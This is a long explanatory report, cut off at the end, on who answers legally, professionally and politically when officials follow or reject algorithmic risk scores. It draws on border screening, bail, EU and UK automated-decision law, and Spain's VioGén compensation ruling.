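# Who answers for the outcome when an officer follows or rejects an algorithm's recommendation

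## What does it mean to answer for a decision made with an algorithm's recommendation?

Many public officials now see a computer system's recommendation when they decide individual cases. A border guard sees a risk score beside a traveller's name, and a welfare caseworker sees a warning flag on a claim. These decision-support systems produce a score, a match or a proposed action, and leave the formal decision to a person. In this report, "officer" means the frontline official who makes or signs that decision. Judges who decide whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail are in much the same position, and much of the evidence comes from them.

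When a decision made with an algorithm's recommendation turns out badly, someone may have to explain it, pay for it or lose a job over it. Identifying that person is harder than it used to be, because the people who chose and set up the software had already made part of the judgement.

In an invented example, a driver pulls up to a booth at a border crossing, and the officer's screen shows a score of 82 out of 100 with the word "search" beside it. The score is a prediction that ranks travellers by how likely they are to be carrying something undeclared. The word "search" is a recommendation, which appears because the border agency decided to recommend a search for every score above 75. If the agency had chosen 85, the same score would not have produced a recommendation. The officer asks two questions, gets ordinary answers and notices nothing odd. She can follow the recommendation by searching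 the car or reject it by waving the car through.

She controls little beyond that last step. A supplier built the software, selected the data behind it and probably knows best where it goes wrong. The agency, as the deploying organisation, chose the system, set the threshold, wrote the training course and decided how many booths to staff, which in practice fixes how long she has for each car. Her supervisor runs the shift and may read the list of recommendations she rejected. *Computer Says No* (Adensamer, Gsenger and Klausner, 2021), a paper on how organisations share responsibility for such systems, describes this division of control as common. The people who must use the software mostly have no say in whether to adopt it, but in many workplaces they keep the final responsibility for the decision.

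Canada is building a system close to the invented case. The Canada Border Services Agency (CBSA) has a tool, the Traveller Compliance Indicator, that combines data the agency already holds and flags travellers at higher risk of breaking border rules. *Traveller Modernization*, a CBSA slide deck for a Senate committee, describes plans to show the officer the indicator next to the traveller's photograph and declaration. The officer would then release the traveller or refer them for a fuller examination. About 60 million people enter Canada by land each year, and the agency expects to save roughly 13 seconds at the booth when a traveller has sent their details ahead.

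Canada's border agency has been testing the tool at six land crossings since 2023 and plans a full roll-out by late 2027, according to CP24's *Border agency expands use of tool to identify 'higher-risk travellers'* (2025). The agency built the tool itself, so it cannot blame an outside supplier if the indicator is badly made. Its spokesperson told reporters that the decision to refer a traveller "rests with the border services officer". But Ebrahim Bagheri, a University of Toronto professor, expects officers to defer to the tool because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for contrary evidence. He based this forecast on how people behave in general and offered no measurements from the six crossings.

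At Canadian airports the chain is longer. An intelligence unit writes "scenarios", combinations of booking and travel details that it associates with a particular threat, and software compares every arriving passenger with them. Targeting officers also pick out passengers by hand from flight lists. They research everyone selected by either method and decide whether to issue a "target", which tells a border officer at the airport to send that passenger for examination. According to the *Review of Air Passenger Targeting by the Canada Border Services Agency (CBSA)* by NSIRA, Canada's national security review body, targeting officers issued targets for only 15 percent of the passengers selected for full assessment in 2019-20. Before deciding, they could query government databases and search social media, which an officer with a queue of cars cannot do.

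### Who can ask the questions

"Accountability" can mean almost anything good about a government, so the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens wanted a definition narrow enough to check against real cases. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), he uses the word only where one party, the actor, has to explain and defend its conduct to another, the forum, which can ask questions and reach a verdict that may have consequences for the actor. The forum can be a court, a parliament, an auditor, a superior or a journalist. The consequences range from fines and dismissal to a ruined public image, and they only need to be possible. Bovens chose "consequences" over "sanctions" partly to include ombudsmen, since many of them cannot punish anyone but still get results.

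The definition excludes many things that agencies like to count as accountability. Publishing the system's error rate is transparency, which helps a forum but does not create one. Consulting travellers' groups before buying the software is participation, and a memo ordering officers to search more cars is control. A log of every rejected recommendation amounts to accountability only if somebody has the standing to ask the officer about an entry and act on the answer.

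*Accountable Artificial Intelligence* (Busuioc, 2020) applies Bovens's definition to public decisions that algorithms inform, and finds that two things need explaining: how the system arrived at its output, and what part that output played in the human decision. The software cannot be the actor, so on Busuioc's account responsibility stays with the people who provide, adopt and use it. At the invented crossing, the officer can explain why she did or did not search, but she probably cannot explain why the score was 82, and whoever can was not at the booth.

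Explaining a decision also requires records. When Canadian targeting officers chose passengers by hand, they did not document their reasons well enough for NSIRA to check whether the choices were lawful. Automated targeting was better documented, contrary to the usual worry about opaque machines. Even so, in at least 28 scenarios NSIRA could not see how the suspected offence met the legal definition of a serious transnational crime, which regulations require for some of the data.

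### Four ways of answering

Bovens counts at least five kinds of forum that a public official may face, and notes that they require different information and apply different standards. Most of the consequences anyone can face for a single decision at a booth fall under four headings.

- **Legal liability** is a duty to compensate for harm or be punished for it, and a court decides on it by fairly detailed rules.
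- **Workplace discipline** comes from the employer, or from a professional tribunal, and ranges from a note on file to dismissal.
- **Political accountability** runs upwards: the agency answers to a minister, the minister to parliament and parliament to voters.
- **Blame** is the judgement by colleagues, superiors or the public that someone is at fault, whether or not the law agrees.

Blame can end a career, but it often doesn't meet Bovens's definition of accountability, because the people who blame someone may never ask for an explanation or listen to one.

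Legal liability, workplace discipline, political accountability and public blame can fall on different people after the same event. Suppose the officer follows the recommendation, finds nothing and breaks a door panel during the search. The driver misses a funeral and posts a video. A court might order the agency, rather than the officer, to pay for the damage. The agency might discipline her for skipping a step in the search manual, even though everyone agrees that she had the right to search. The minister might have to explain to a committee why the threshold was 75. The public might blame the officer because she is the only person shown in the video, or might blame the algorithm and its supplier, which could lose its next contract even if it owes the driver nothing.

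Bovens calls the underlying difficulty the problem of many hands, in which so many people contributed to the outcome that outsiders struggle to tell who did what. He describes four ways for a forum to deal with it. It can treat the organisation as a single actor, as courts often do. It can start at the top, so that the minister takes the criticism in public and superiors deal with their subordinates internally. It can make any member answer for the whole organisation, which Bovens thinks suits only special cases such as a cabinet. Or it can judge each official by their own contribution, which he considers morally much the best option.

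It is also the hardest to apply here. Bovens's example is a doctor before a disciplinary tribunal, which examines the doctor's own performance. The border officer's contribution is a yes or no recorded with her name and the time, while the algorithm's threshold may have been set at a meeting with no minutes. Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control?*, argues from real border searches that officers can be personally liable for what is in effect the algorithm's decision. Adensamer and colleagues worry about the opposite result, a "responsibility vacuum" in which nobody can identify a responsible person.

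### Followed or rejected, right or wrong

Whether an officer is asked to explain a decision depends a great deal on how the case turned out. The officer either followed the recommendation or rejected it, and that choice turned out either right or wrong, which makes four combinations. "Right" and "wrong" here describe only the outcome, since an officer can have excellent reasons to search a car and still find nothing in the boot.

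The combinations also differ in who ever finds out, as a comparison of the border search with a bail decision makes plain.

| | Border: system recommends a search | Bail: system recommends detention | Bail: system recommends release |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Followed and right** | The search turns up contraband. Everyone involved knows. | The detained person would have offended. Nobody can be sure. | The released person comes to court and commits no crime. The file shows it. |
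| **Followed and wrong** | The search finds nothing. Officer and traveller know at once. | The detained person would have done no harm. Nobody can be sure. | The released person commits a crime. The police know, and perhaps the press. |
| **Rejected and right** | The traveller drives on with nothing to hide. Nobody checks. | The released person comes to court and commits no crime. The file shows it. | The detained person would have offended. Nobody can be sure. |
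| **Rejected and wrong** | The traveller drives on with contraband. Nobody knows unless it surfaces later. | The released person commits a crime. The police know, and perhaps the press. | The detained person would have done no harm. Nobody can be sure. |

Officers who follow a recommendation can often be wrong. EDRi's *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU’s highest court* reports that the court, ruling on the automated screening of airline passenger records, cited an official estimate that five out of six people the software picks out are false matches. EDRi is a network of digital rights groups and a critic of the screening. Such an error mostly harms the traveller. An officer who rightly rejects a recommendation gets no credit at the border, because nobody opens the boot to confirm that it was empty. If she wrongly rejects one, the error may never be discovered, or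 it may come out in damaging circumstances, with a record showing that the system had proposed a search.

People who set bail have lost their posts because of this imbalance. Ouss and Stevenson (2022), in *Does Cash Bail Deter Misconduct?*, recall a man who drove into a Wisconsin parade and killed six people after being released on $1,000 bail. The press attacked the legal officials involved, and the court commissioner who had set the bail was moved from criminal cases to other work. Nobody could mount a similar campaign over a needless detention, because nobody observes what the detained person would have done if released. A veteran judge who spoke anonymously to the New York news outlet City Limits described the headline that judges dread: "Why was this guy out?" Setting high bail also carries some risk. The City Limits article mentions Henry Bauer, a judge in Troy, New York, who lost his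 post in 2004 after setting bail of $25,000 for a defendant accused of stealing cigarettes. But according to the article, the press is much more likely to attack a low bail than a high one.

Errors that nobody can see in a single case sometimes show up across many cases. In February 2018 Philadelphia's new district attorney stopped asking for cash bail on 25 lower-level charges, though the magistrates who set bail could still impose it. Ouss and Stevenson found that release with no money or supervision attached became 11 percentage points more common, a rise of 22 percent, with no detectable increase in missed court dates or new crimes. Many of the earlier conditions had apparently been pointless. Ouss and Stevenson suggest one possible explanation, which is that magistrates face consequences when leniency goes wrong but never for needless strictness. The reform did not change the number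 of people in jail, so the study provides little evidence about needless detention.

Neither the parade case nor the Philadelphia result depends on an algorithm. Officials had reason to fear visible errors long before they had risk scores. As the two bail columns of the table show, a judge risks a public disaster by rejecting a recommendation to detain or by following a recommendation to release. Fear of visible errors therefore pushes judges towards severity, which looks like deference to the algorithm only when the recommendation is also severe. So a study which finds that judges follow harsh recommendations has not yet shown that they defer to software.

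All this assumes that officials think about the forum before they act. Bovens expects many of them to, because although accountability comes after the event, people anticipate a bad verdict and adjust. We therefore need evidence on two questions. The first is who is made to answer when the outcome is bad, which we can study through statutes, court rulings, disciplinary files and what the public says when asked. The second is whether expecting to answer changes the decision. Studying that requires comparing what officers do when they expect to answer for rejecting a recommendation with what they do when they don't. The answer to one question is a poor guide to the other. For example, courts may never have held an officer liable for waving a flagged car through, but an officer may still search every car the system flags because she believes they would.

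## Must the officer follow the recommendation, and whose decision is it in law?

The law usually does not require an officer to search every car that an algorithm flags. A legislature can make a computer's output binding or allow fully automated decisions, as Dutch law does for some tax assessments. But where a statute leaves the decision to an official, she may consult the recommendation and usually may not treat it as an order. British, American and EU law reach this result in different ways, and most of the resulting duties fall on the official's organisation.

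### The duty to exercise discretion

In administrative law, discretion is a choice that a statute leaves to an official, and English courts have long held that the official must actually make that choice. In *Lavender v Minister of Housing and Local Government* (1970), a company wanted to dig gravel from good farmland. The decision belonged to the housing minister, who refused because his policy was to refuse whenever the agriculture minister objected. The High Court cancelled the refusal. The housing minister could consult his colleague and give the objection great weight, but his policy had in effect handed the decision to someone Parliament had not chosen to make it.

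A related rule bars officials from "fettering" their discretion, which means binding themselves to a policy that allows no exceptions. In *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology*, decided the same year, the ministry refused investment grants for any item costing less than £25, which excluded the company's gas cylinders. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, upheld the refusal. The judges held that an authority with many similar applications may adopt a precise policy if it stays willing to listen to anyone with something new to say.

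The £25 limit worked much like the threshold of 75 at the invented border crossing. Neither case concerned software, so the comparison is by analogy, though not a strained one. The agency may adopt the threshold, and officers may follow it in ordinary cases, provided they are still willing to listen to a driver with an unusual explanation. If the statute leaves the choice to the officer's judgement, an instruction to search every car above 75 whatever the driver says would be unlawful. An officer also can't reject recommendations on a whim, because her reasons have to relate to the case in front of her.

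In law the decision normally belongs to the public authority, even though one officer made it. *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* (1943) established that an official's decision in a British government department counts as the minister's own. Huq (2026) takes the view in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* that the authority also remains legally responsible when AI informs the decision. Some police powers depend more on the individual officer. A British constable who arrests someone on suspicion must have reasonable grounds in his or her own mind, and the House of Lords held in *O'Hara* (1996) that a superior's order alone does not supply them. An algorithm's recommendation to arrest presumably wouldn't supply them on its own either, although the information behind it might.

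Huq's main concern is what an authority must find out before it relies on a recommendation. Since the *Tameside* case of 1976, public authorities have had to take reasonable steps to obtain the information a decision needs. In that case, a newly elected council had decided to keep its grammar schools, and the education secretary ordered it to carry out the previous council's plan to replace them. He doubted that the council could select pupils in time, since teachers had threatened not to cooperate. He lost because he had never established whether the council could manage reasonably well without the teachers' help. Huq argues that when a recommendation materially influences a decision, the authority's duty should extend to checking whether the system is suitable and reliable.

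This duty to inquire is currently not very demanding. Courts let the authority choose its own inquiries and intervene only when no reasonable authority could have thought it knew enough. Paul Craig, who wrote a leading textbook on administrative law, questions whether that is sufficient where AI contributes heavily to a decision, and suggests closer scrutiny where fundamental rights are at risk. Huq thinks the existing test is adequate, because facts about the system's reliability become central once an authority relies on it. On either view, the authority is responsible for the inquiries, rather than the officer.

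A court that finds a breach of these rules will normally cancel the decision and require the authority to decide again. Compensation is subject to separate conditions.

### What Wisconsin's judges may do with a risk score

The best-known American ruling on the subject is *State v. Loomis*, which the Supreme Court of Wisconsin decided in 2016. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to trying to flee a traffic officer and to driving a car without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included scores from COMPAS, a commercial risk-assessment tool, which rated him a high risk for reoffending. The judge referred to the scores and sentenced him to six years in prison, followed by supervision. Loomis argued that using the scores violated his right to due process because the supplier kept its formula secret and because the scores described groups of people, while he was entitled to an individualized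 sentence.

The court upheld the sentence and set limits on future use. A judge may consider a COMPAS score when weighing an alternative to prison for a low-risk offender, assessing whether someone can live safely under supervision, or setting the conditions of supervision. The judge may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, or treat it as the determining factor in whether someone can live safely under supervision. The judge must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence. These limits are hard to follow in practice because a judge who concludes that a defendant is too dangerous for supervision has more or less chosen prison.

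The court also required written warnings in every pre-sentence report that contains a COMPAS score. They tell the judge that:

- the supplier has invoked trade secrecy to avoid disclosing how it weighs the factors;
- the scores identify groups of high-risk offenders and cannot pick out a particular high-risk individual;
- the tool compares defendants with a national sample, and no study had yet validated it on Wisconsin's population;
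- some studies have raised the question of whether it disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk;
- its developers intended it for decisions by the prison and probation authorities, and not for sentencing.

The decision therefore remains with the judge, whose own account is the main evidence of how he or she made it. Loomis's judge said at a later hearing that he would have imposed the same sentence without the score, and the Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted that. An appeal court has no good way to test such a statement, and the judge, having already seen the score, may not be able to test it either.

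### EU law on solely automated decisions

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or EU or national law authorises it and lays down safeguards. A public agency will generally need to rely on the third. The duties fall on the "controller", the organisation that determines why and how to use the personal data, and not on the individual caseworker.

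The GDPR mostly does not cover policing. A separate 2016 directive governs the use of personal data to prevent, investigate and prosecute crime. Its Article 11 requires member states to prohibit solely automated decisions that have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them. A state can authorise exceptions by law, but must then guarantee at least the right to human intervention. Consent and contract are not exceptions here. A welfare caseworker therefore usually works under Article 22 of the GDPR, and a detective under a national version of Article 11. A border officer may come under either, depending on whether she is checking a visa or looking for smuggled drugs.

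Many flags fall outside both provisions because their effects are too slight. The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, examined this in *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024), an opinion on software that selects tax returns and benefit claims for manual checks. In its view, the extra time and trouble of a light, ordinary check does not normally affect a person significantly. Effects that last, recur or spread to other settings can, and automatically storing or sharing the result of a risk selection may soon have a significant effect. By that reasoning, Article 22 probably does not apply to a flag that leads to one extra search at the border, but it might apply to a flag that leads to a search on every trip for ten years.

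### When a score is already a decision

A lender refused a loan to a German woman, called OQ in the case papers, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a credit agency. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and how it had scored her. The agency described its method in broad terms but withheld the details as a trade secret. It also said that it only supplied scores and that its customers made the decisions. If that was right, Article 22 of the GDPR did not apply to SCHUFA.

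In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) rejected the argument. It held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on the score in deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The Court was worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the logic behind the score, and the bank couldn't explain it because it generally did not know it. The Court also described Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies whether or not the affected person invokes it.

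The law may therefore treat an algorithm's output as the decision even when an officer acts last. Suppose a supplier calculates a fraud score for a welfare agency, and caseworkers refuse almost every claim that scores above 90. On the Court's reasoning, the score is probably the decision, even though a caseworker signed every refusal. It would then be unlawful unless a statute authorises it with proper safeguards. The supplier could also owe the claimant an explanation if it counts as a controller in its own right, which it usually doesn't if it only processes data on the agency's instructions.

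The ruling depends heavily on its facts. Verfassungsblog (2023) observed that the score counted as a decision because the German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse "in almost all cases". The CJEU did not specify what percentage of scores a decision-maker must follow to be drawing strongly on them. A high rate of agreement does not prove that officers aren't thinking, since they would also agree with a very accurate system nearly every time. Canada's targeting officers are outside the Court's jurisdiction but provide a contrast, since most passengers selected for full assessment there never became targets.

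### Reviewing every match

The same Court had described a human reviewer's duties in more detail in *Ligue des droits humains* (C-817/19), its 2022 ruling on airline passenger records. Under a 2016 EU directive, airlines send these records to a national unit, which compares them with police databases and with criteria it has set in advance. Someone in the unit must individually review every match by non-automated means before passing it to the police or another authority. The Court upheld the directive, but only by interpreting it narrowly.

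The Court required member states to give reviewers clear and precise rules, with objective criteria for checking whether a match points to someone who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. Reviewers must also check that the automated processing did not discriminate. Units must document their reviews so that others can verify that they acted lawfully. The authorities that receive a match must take the reviewer's result into account and, where appropriate, prefer it to the computer's. The Court also ruled out self-learning systems that can change the assessment criteria without human intervention, partly because it may be impossible to understand why such a program flagged a passenger.

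Because most automated matches are false, travellers depend heavily on that review. This is also one of the few settings in which judges have both required a review and specified what it must involve. However, the ruling covers passenger records, so an officer with another kind of risk score cannot assume that the same standards apply.

### The AI Act, from December 2027

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, will regulate the reviewer's position more broadly. Its list of high-risk uses covers many systems in policing, border control, welfare and the courts. Article 14 requires the supplier to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse that output in any particular situation. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the Act names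 explicitly. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can lift that requirement for police and border authorities where it would be disproportionate.

Article 26 requires the deploying organisation to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. The organisation must also follow the supplier's instructions, monitor how the system works and keep its logs. Together, the two articles require the supplier and the deploying organisation to make rejection possible. Neither article guarantees that an officer will not suffer at work for rejecting a recommendation.

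The high-risk rules do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation the EU published on 24 July, postponed them, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026) records. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date for the listed uses as 2 December 2027. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*, an account of the political deal behind the change, the later date covers law enforcement and border management. Until then, data-protection law and national administrative law govern these decisions.

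### Britain's "meaningful human involvement"

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU and has since rewritten this part of it. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The new rules, fully in force since 5 February 2026, let organisations take significant decisions about people by computer alone in many more situations, as long as they tell the person, let them make representations and contest the decision, and provide human intervention on request. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance* (2026) quotes the British regulator describing the change as a move from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards".

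The amended *Data Protection Act 2018* sets parallel rules for the police, but it lets a force drop the safeguards where that is necessary to protect, for example, an investigation or public security. A person must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable and be meaningfully involved in doing so. An automated decision can therefore take effect before any officer has looked at it.

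For the intelligence services, the 2025 Act requires much less human involvement to take a decision outside the restriction. A decision counts as entirely automated only if the process gives no human being an "opportunity" to accept, reject or influence it. If an analyst could have rejected each recommendation but approved a thousand in a row without reading them, none of those decisions would fall under the restriction.

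| Rules | Who they cover | When a decision counts as automated | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Most EU organisations, including welfare agencies | Solely automated processing, which can include a score on which others draw strongly | Prohibition, with exceptions for contract, consent and legal authorisation |
| Police directive, Article 11 | EU police and other criminal-justice authorities | Solely automated processing | Prohibition, unless a law authorises the decision and provides safeguards |
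| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | Most UK organisations | No meaningful human involvement | Permission with safeguards, and tighter limits for sensitive data |
| UK police rules, sections 50A to 50D | UK police and other criminal-justice authorities | No meaningful human involvement | Permission with safeguards, which later human reconsideration can sometimes replace |
| UK intelligence rules, sections 96 and 97 | UK intelligence services | No opportunity for a human to accept, reject or influence the decision | Prohibition, with exceptions |

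Under the general and police rules, ministers can also make regulations, with Parliament's approval, setting out which kinds of case do or do not count as having meaningful human involvement. A future government could in principle use such regulations to say that a brief look at the screen is enough.

### What a signature can do

Every row of the table depends on how much a human took part in the decision. Once someone has taken part sufficiently, the special regime no longer applies, and the person affected loses the rights that came with it, such as the right to contest the outcome under Article 22. Huq notes that this holds in Britain even where AI materially influenced the outcome. An organisation that would rather not provide those rights has a reason to put an officer at the end of the process, and an officer who signs quickly costs the least. Wagner calls this arrangement quasi-automation.

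The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, has found something similar among private employers. According to its *Meaningful human involvement*, part of a 2026 report on automated recruitment, most of the employers it dealt with believed that their software only supported decisions, because a manager looked at the candidates' scores and made the selection. The evidence it saw indicated that these employers were in practice making solely automated decisions. In one of its case studies, a tool marks candidates red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review every score, but concentrates on the greens and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO treats those rejections as solely automated, even though a person clicked the button each time.

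So the same hiring manager, working through a single list, legally makes some of the decisions and only passes on others. The same reasoning applies to public officials, such as a caseworker who studies the doubtful claims but accepts the flagged refusals without examining them.

The draft guidance in ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) describes what a reviewer such as the manager should do. The reviewer should assess the decision while that can still change the outcome, and should have the discretion and authority to alter it. They should have enough training to understand the system's logic, limitations and risks, and should take account of the data behind the decision. This applies to every case, so spot checks are not enough, because unchecked cases have had no human involvement. Helping to design the system does not count as involvement either. The organisation should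 also record how the human took part. The guidance is still not final. ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published in November, lists the regulator's products on automated decisions as forthcoming.

The ICO had already warned in its 2019 guidance that reviewers should not "routinely" apply the system's recommendation. The Dutch authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, sets a similar standard that is stricter in one respect. The official must know how the automated process works and understand how it shapes the final decision, and the organisation must be able to account for this so that the person selected can defend themselves in court. In its final guidance of July 2025, the authority expects reviewers to consider all relevant factors, including those the algorithm never received, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*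 (2025).

The invented border officer would do badly against these standards. She has the authority to wave the car through, and she decides before anything happens to the driver. She also has the driver's answers, which the software lacks. But she sees a score of 82 with no explanation of what produced it, and her agency's training probably did not teach her where the tool goes wrong. If she searches the car only because the software recommended it, her involvement looks much like the manager's glance at a red candidate. She could not fix most of this by trying harder, because the remedies are up to the agency.

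It is hard for a person who has received one refusal letter to prove that the review was a token gesture. They would need evidence of how often officers reject recommendations, how long they spend on each case and what their screens display, but this is in the organisation's own records, which the person does not have. The courts have also given little guidance, and Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) quotes a remark about the "scarce precedents" from EU and national courts.

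In the most prominent recent penalty, the Dutch authority fined Uber €824,990,000 in August 2026, chiefly because its systems had suspended drivers suspected of fraud, and suspended or permanently removed drivers with low customer ratings. *Automated decisions* (2026), from the French authority CNIL, explains that these counted as automated decisions because no human intervened at all. The case therefore did not test whether nominal human approval is enough. If a clerk at Uber had clicked "approve" on each suspension, the authority would have had to show that the clerk did no real review, which is harder to prove. Uber maintains that it never automated permanent removals, according to a report carried by Euronext. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* notes that the company has appealed.

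Some scholars have concluded that the whole approach is wrong. The lawyer Jeremias Adam-Prassl, in *The Right to a Human Decision*, considers the purposes that Article 22 might serve, from accuracy to dignity, and finds that it "has failed on all counts". He wants the law to secure human involvement before and after the individual decision as well, and to provide better ways to contest it. Ben Green doubts that people can do the oversight that such rules assign them. SCHUFA is some evidence against the most pessimistic view, because the Court looked past a formal human decision to what the banks actually did. But it relied on a clear factual finding, which few claimants will have.

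Stricter standards for reviewers may also expose them to blame. Several respondents to the Dutch authority's consultation on its guidance asked how an organisation can prevent responsibility for the whole decision process from ending up with the person who reviews the output, according to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Samenvatting Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst* (2025). They had reason to ask, because an agency that trains an officer, gives her the authority to reject a recommendation and records her approval does much of what regulators want, but also creates evidence that a mistake was hers.

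## Who is liable when the officer follows a wrong recommendation?

An officer who signs a mistaken decision seldom pays the compensation. In the best-documented cases, a ministry or a city paid. In one, Spanish police accepted a computer's low risk estimate for a woman whose husband then killed her. In others, police in the United States arrested people because facial-recognition software had matched them to someone else's picture.

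### From questionnaire to protection

Since 2007, Spanish police have used a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a man will attack his partner or former partner again. The Interior Ministry developed and runs the system, so the supplier and the deploying organisation are the same body. VioGén covered 106,972 active cases on 30 September 2026, according to AIthropology Lab's *Who bears the burden of proof* (2026).

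When a woman reports violence, an officer interviews her and fills in a form, marking items such as weapons, jealousy, drug use and economic dependence as present or absent. Molina Sánchez (2026), in *Violencia de género y omisión administrativa*, stresses that the officer should not rely only on her account but should also look for witnesses, medical reports and criminal records. Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén* explains that the software gives each answer a fixed weight and adds up the results to determine a risk level. Since 2019 a second calculation has looked for signs of a lethal attack, and it can raise the level automatically. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* (2020) reports that the ministry's psychologist declined to disclose either formula.

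Each risk level comes with protection measures that the police must apply immediately. At the lowest level, these are little more than occasional contact, while at the highest, the police may guard the woman's home around the clock and track the man's movements. The form also goes to the judge who decides whether to order the man to stay away. The recommendation in VioGén is therefore the risk level and its measures, and an officer follows it by leaving the level unchanged.

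Officers can almost certainly raise the risk level the algorithm recommends but not lower it, though accounts differ. *La responsabilidad patrimonial del Estado por defectuoso control de la valoración* (2021), by Magro Servet, a judge of Spain's Supreme Court, draws on a ruling that quotes the procedure, under which officers may change the level only upwards. AlgorithmWatch and Eticas also mention only increases, as does the 2026 account of the current rules. The New York Times' *An Algorithm Told Police She Was Safe. Then Her Husband Killed Her* (2024) reports that officers are trained to overrule the system when the evidence calls for it, which could mean raising or lowering the level.

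The most quoted figure about VioGén is that officers accept its score about 95 percent of the time. AlgorithmWatch traces the figure to a 2014 study. The New York Times attributed the same figure to officials ten years later without saying when it was measured, so it may well describe a version of the system that the police no longer use. And if officers can't lower a score, some of the 95 percent comes from officers who thought a score was too high but had to accept it. How often officers use their power to raise a "low" score would be more informative, but nobody seems to have published that number. Why so many officers leave the score unchanged is a separate question, which involves workload and training as well as trust in the software.

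The newspaper also reviewed reports from a Spanish judicial agency on 98 women whose partners or former partners killed them after a VioGén assessment. The system had scored 55 of them, or 56 percent, as negligible or low risk. At the time of the article, 83 percent of the women in active cases had those scores. This suggests the scores carried some information about who was in danger, although the comparison is rough because the two groups come from different years. The ministry objected that some of the killings happened more than a year after the first assessment and that a different partner had committed others. It refused to release the scores of all 247 women killed after an assessment since 2007, which would have settled part of the argument.

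A low score can be a reasonable estimate even if the woman is later murdered. Killings are rare even among women who report violence, at around 0.03 percent of the ministry's 814,000 recorded victims, and no questionnaire will identify most of the women who will be killed without also flagging a great many whom nobody will attack. A court has to decide the narrower question of whether this woman's risk level was too low given what the police knew or could have found out.

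### The ministry pays

Stefany González Escarraman went to the Guardia Civil, Spain's rural police force, near Seville in September 2016. Her husband had punched her, and an object he threw had hit their three-year-old son. VioGén returned "no apreciado" (no appreciable risk), which was then the lowest of five levels. The officers did not change the score. The next day a judge refused a protection order, citing the score and the husband's lack of a criminal record. Her husband stabbed her to death about a month later.

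Her parents and two sons claimed about €376,000 in compensation from the state. On 30 September 2020 the Audiencia Nacional, a national court that hears claims against ministries, ordered the Interior Ministry to pay €20,000 to each parent and €70,000 to each son. The Local's *Spanish court orders compensation for gender victim's family* (2020) reported the total of €180,000. The court awarded less than the family claimed partly because the police had caused the death only indirectly, after the husband's crime and the judge's refusal.

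The state's lawyer had a reasonable defence, since no rule bound the judge to the police assessment and the woman's lawyer had not appealed against the refusal. A majority of the Council of State, which advises the government on such claims, had recommended rejecting this one. The Audiencia Nacional accepted that the officers had followed the procedure on forms and information. It still held the ministry liable because the initial estimate was inadequate and had deprived both the woman and the judge of something they needed. The court reasoned that a police score does not decide the judge's ruling but is specialist information that a judge will use.

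A dissenting opinion in the Council of State persuaded the court. The dissenters called the assessment negligent and listed what the officers had missed or ignored. A doctor had recorded injuries to the woman's face and neck, while the husband had none. She had described an earlier attempt by him to kill his first wife. His mother had seen the assault, and nobody seems to have followed that up. Five days after the report, he burst into a municipal office where staff were interviewing his wife, who was so frightened that she wet herself. The Guardia Civil was in touch with that office six days before the killing and still didn't raise the risk level.

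Lawyers disagree about whose error this was. Estévez Mendoza, in *Inteligencia artificial y violencia contra las mujeres*, describes the ruling as state liability for a "calculation error". Magro Servet emphasizes a defective investigation, and the dissent supports that reading, since most of its complaints concern inquiries the officers never made. But even if the tool calculated the score correctly from incomplete answers, the officers could have raised it. The distinction made no difference to the family. Molina Sánchez argues that compensation is due whether the tool or the person using it was at fault, because the administration answers for both.

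The ministry wrote VioGén itself. If it had bought the software from a company, the family's claim would look the same, but the ministry would have a strong interest in proving a calculation error so that it could try to recover the compensation from the supplier.

The court did not rule on the judge's role. To recover damages for it, the family would first have needed a formal finding of judicial error through a separate procedure. Spanish courts do make the state pay for failures in the justice system. The Tribunal Supremo's *Sentencia nº 1263/2018* (2018) awarded €600,000 to a woman whose former partner had killed their daughter during an unsupervised visit that a court had allowed. That claim did not involve a risk score, but the Escarraman award was modest by comparison.

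### Proving that protection would have worked

As written, Spanish law is generous to people the state has harmed. The administration must compensate for damage caused by a public service, even one that worked normally, if the injured person had no legal duty to bear that damage. The claimant does not have to prove fault. Many scholars dislike this rule, and Molina Sánchez notes that the courts sometimes require fault under another name. Claimants must still prove that the service caused the damage, which is hard when a murderer directly caused the death.

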